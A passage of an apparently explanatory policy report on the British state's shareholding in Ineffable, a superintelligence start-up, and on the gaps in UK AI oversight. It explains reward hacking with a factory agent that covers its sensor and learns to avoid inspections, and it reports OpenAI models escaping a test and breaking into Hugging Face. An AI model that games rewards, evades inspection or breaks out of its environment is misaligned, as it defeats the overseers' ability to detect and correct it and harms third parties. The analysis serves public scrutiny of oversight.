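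That situation may not be far off. The AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). In the letter Burnham read to the committee, the institute said that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

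Ineffable may also automate some of its own research. Kahn took its hiring of Junhyuk Oh, who had used AI to discover new learning rules, as a sign that it would. In Oh's published experiment, people still chose the games and ran the process, so it was a step towards the tipping point Burnham described but well short of it. The government now owns shares in Ineffable, where Oh works.

### Why rewards can go wrong

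A reinforcement learning agent looks for whatever earns the most reward, including methods its designers never considered. For example, designers who want clean air might give an agent running a simulated factory more reward when a pollution sensor gives a low reading. Cleaning the exhaust slows production, whereas covering the sensor brings the reading to zero at once, so an agent that tries both will learn to cover the sensor.

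Inspections can create a similar problem. If the agent earns one point an hour, it loses 24 points when an inspection stops it for a day. An agent that found a way to avoid inspections would score higher, even though nobody had rewarded it for escaping supervision.

Systems already in use have done something similar outside a simulation. In 2026, OpenAI models looking for ways to cheat on a test escaped the test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the information they needed. The Labour MP Alex Sobel described the incident in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

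A superlearner might be harder to supervise than a language model. People can often read some of a language model's reasoning in English, but Huang and Lin expect Ineffable's agents to develop "non-human strategies" for reasoning, which people might struggle to follow. However, an agent trained without human text would start with no knowledge of how people think or how to deceive them. It is not clear which effect would matter more.

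### What Silver and Ineffable have said about safety

In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton acknowledged that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data could make AI harder to interpret. They also saw safety benefits, since an agent could respond to people's reactions and a bad reward could be corrected gradually.

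These benefits depend on catching the error in time. The designers of the imaginary factory could correct the reward once they noticed the covered sensor, but they might not notice it if the agent had also learned to avoid inspections.

The essay discusses a general approach to AI and is not a safety plan for Ineffable. In their April announcements, the government, the fund, the Bank and Sequoia did not explain how the company would keep its system under control. Sovereign AI promised Ineffable access to "the unique levers of the British state" without mentioning any safety condition.

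No agreement between Ineffable and the AI Security Institute was publicly known by December 2026. Google DeepMind has a memorandum of understanding with the Institute on security and safety research, announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). The Institute mostly tests leading models before their release, and Ineffable has no model to release, so the lack of an agreement is not surprising. The lack will matter more once the company is training a capable agent.

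### British law in December 2026

Britain has no general AI law and no law aimed at the development of superintelligence. A minister told the House of Lords on 28 September that existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Data protection, competition and equality law also apply to AI.

This arrangement works reasonably well for a hospital that uses AI to read scans, because the hospital and the product already have regulators. It barely applies to Ineffable, because a laboratory that trains an agent in a simulator has no customers, so there is no point of use. Data protection law can constrain companies that train models on people's writing, but it has little effect on a system trained without human data.

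Ineffable could still have to pay for harm it caused. A British legal taskforce found a range of circumstances in which private law could make businesses liable for harm done by AI, even unintended harm, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. This gives companies a reason to be careful, but claims come after the harm, and a very large accident could cost more than the company has.

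Two bills before Parliament would go further:

- The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Sobel proposed adding a "kill switch" power to shut down dangerous AI. On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill.
- Sobel's own Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced in September, would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

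Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its ability to displace or circumvent human authorities in a way that could seriously damage national security. An Ineffable system that only proved theorems might fall outside that definition, but it would be much harder to exclude one that could discover "all knowledge", and the bill also covers precursors. If the bill passed, the state could own part of a company whose stated goal was illegal.

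The government intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Reaching agreement could take a long time. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that President Trump told a United Nations meeting in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham called for global standards at the same meeting. In a letter that month, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

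### The conflict of interest

The argument that the government has a conflict of interest has three premises:

1. An owner gains when its company grows quickly.
2. An overseer may have to slow the company down.
3. The same government is both owner and overseer.

If all three hold, ministers have a reason to go easy on Ineffable.

One counterargument is that the holding is too small to influence anyone. If the public owns 0.66% of Ineffable and the company's value reaches $100 billion, the stake would be worth $660 million (£490 million), or about three hours of British public spending. A sensible minister would not risk a disaster for that amount. A private investor can lose only the money invested, but voters would also hold ministers responsible for any wider harm, so the government has more reason to be careful.

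Reputation probably gives ministers a stronger motive than money to avoid restricting Ineffable. They presented the company as evidence that Britain could be an "AI maker", so restricting it would embarrass them and might drive its researchers abroad. But they would have much the same motive if the state owned no shares, as is the case with Google DeepMind. The investment adds a little to the conflict any government has when it both promotes and regulates an industry.

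Because the government has few powers over AI development, the conflict of interest is more likely to delay legislation than to lead it to block a regulator's order. In a Lords debate on 16 June, a minister cited both the Institute's testing and the £500 million fund in her opening answer. When a peer then asked her to give the Institute power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models, she pointed to existing regulators instead, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This doesn't show that the investment affected her answer, since the government relied on existing regulators before it owned any shares in Ineffable.

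Another reply is that the investors and the safety researchers work in separate bodies. The fund's investment committee does not run the Institute, and the Bank has its own management. But Kendall was responsible for both the fund and the Institute when the government made the investment. The Cabinet Office has since taken over the Institute and also announces the fund's deals, so the separation is clearer among officials than among ministers.

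The British state handles a much larger conflict of this kind in nuclear power. It owns a large part of Sizewell C, a power station under construction in Suffolk, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation has statutory powers to license the site and stop unsafe work. The AI Security Institute, which describes itself as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government", has no comparable powers.

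### Whether ownership brings access, and what oversight would require

Owning shares might also give the state an early view of what Ineffable is building, as supporters can argue, but the accounts and budgets that small shareholders usually get would not reveal that an agent had learned to avoid inspections. Investors often have to keep what they learn confidential, so the fund might not be free to pass technical information to the Institute. The state doesn't need shares to get this view, since the Institute has tested Anthropic's models and signed its agreement with Google DeepMind without owning shares in either company.

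Even good access does not amount to oversight. In the June debate, a peer said the Institute had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the Institute had tested the models but did not say it could have stopped the launch.

In *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified most of the missing powers. The table applies four of them to Ineffable.

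| What an overseer would need | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A legal right to examine the system | Access is voluntary, and no agreement with Ineffable is known |
| Independent checks on safety claims | The Institute has the expertise but can't insist on a check |
| Prompt reports of incidents | No general duty to report AI incidents |
| Power to stop dangerous work | No specific power over AI training |

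The committee also listed controls on training and on the use of AI inside a company. These may matter most for Ineffable because it may train agents for years before it releases anything, and tests before release would come too late if an agent caused harm while still in the lab. FutureSearch reported that the company's training cluster came online in June.

Without a new law, the government could make Ineffable's time on public supercomputers conditional on letting the Institute examine the agents trained there. Ineffable could refuse and use only Google's machines, but the condition would give it a reason to start working with the Institute. Someone with no responsibility for the investment would still need to make the decisions about safety.

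### Criticism from campaigners and Parliament

No safety campaigner or parliamentarian was found to have criticised the investment in Ineffable on safety grounds by December 2026. PauseAI responded to the speech in which Kendall praised the deal, but did not mention the public stake. Sobel did not mention it either when he argued in PoliticsHome for a ban.

The campaigners have concentrated on larger companies whose models have already caused incidents, but their general arguments apply to Ineffable too, so their silence about it is not approval. Geoffrey Irving, until recently the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) was describing the kind of AI that Ineffable says it wants to build.

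Some campaigners support public investment in British AI while opposing superintelligence. Luciana Berger of ControlAI, the group that drafted Sobel's bill, told Fortune (2026) that success would mean "serious and significant investment" in sovereign AI and official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. The government could back chip designers or medical AI and still recognise that threat. Its sovereign AI investment in Ineffable is harder to reconcile with such recognition, because the company's purpose is superintelligence.
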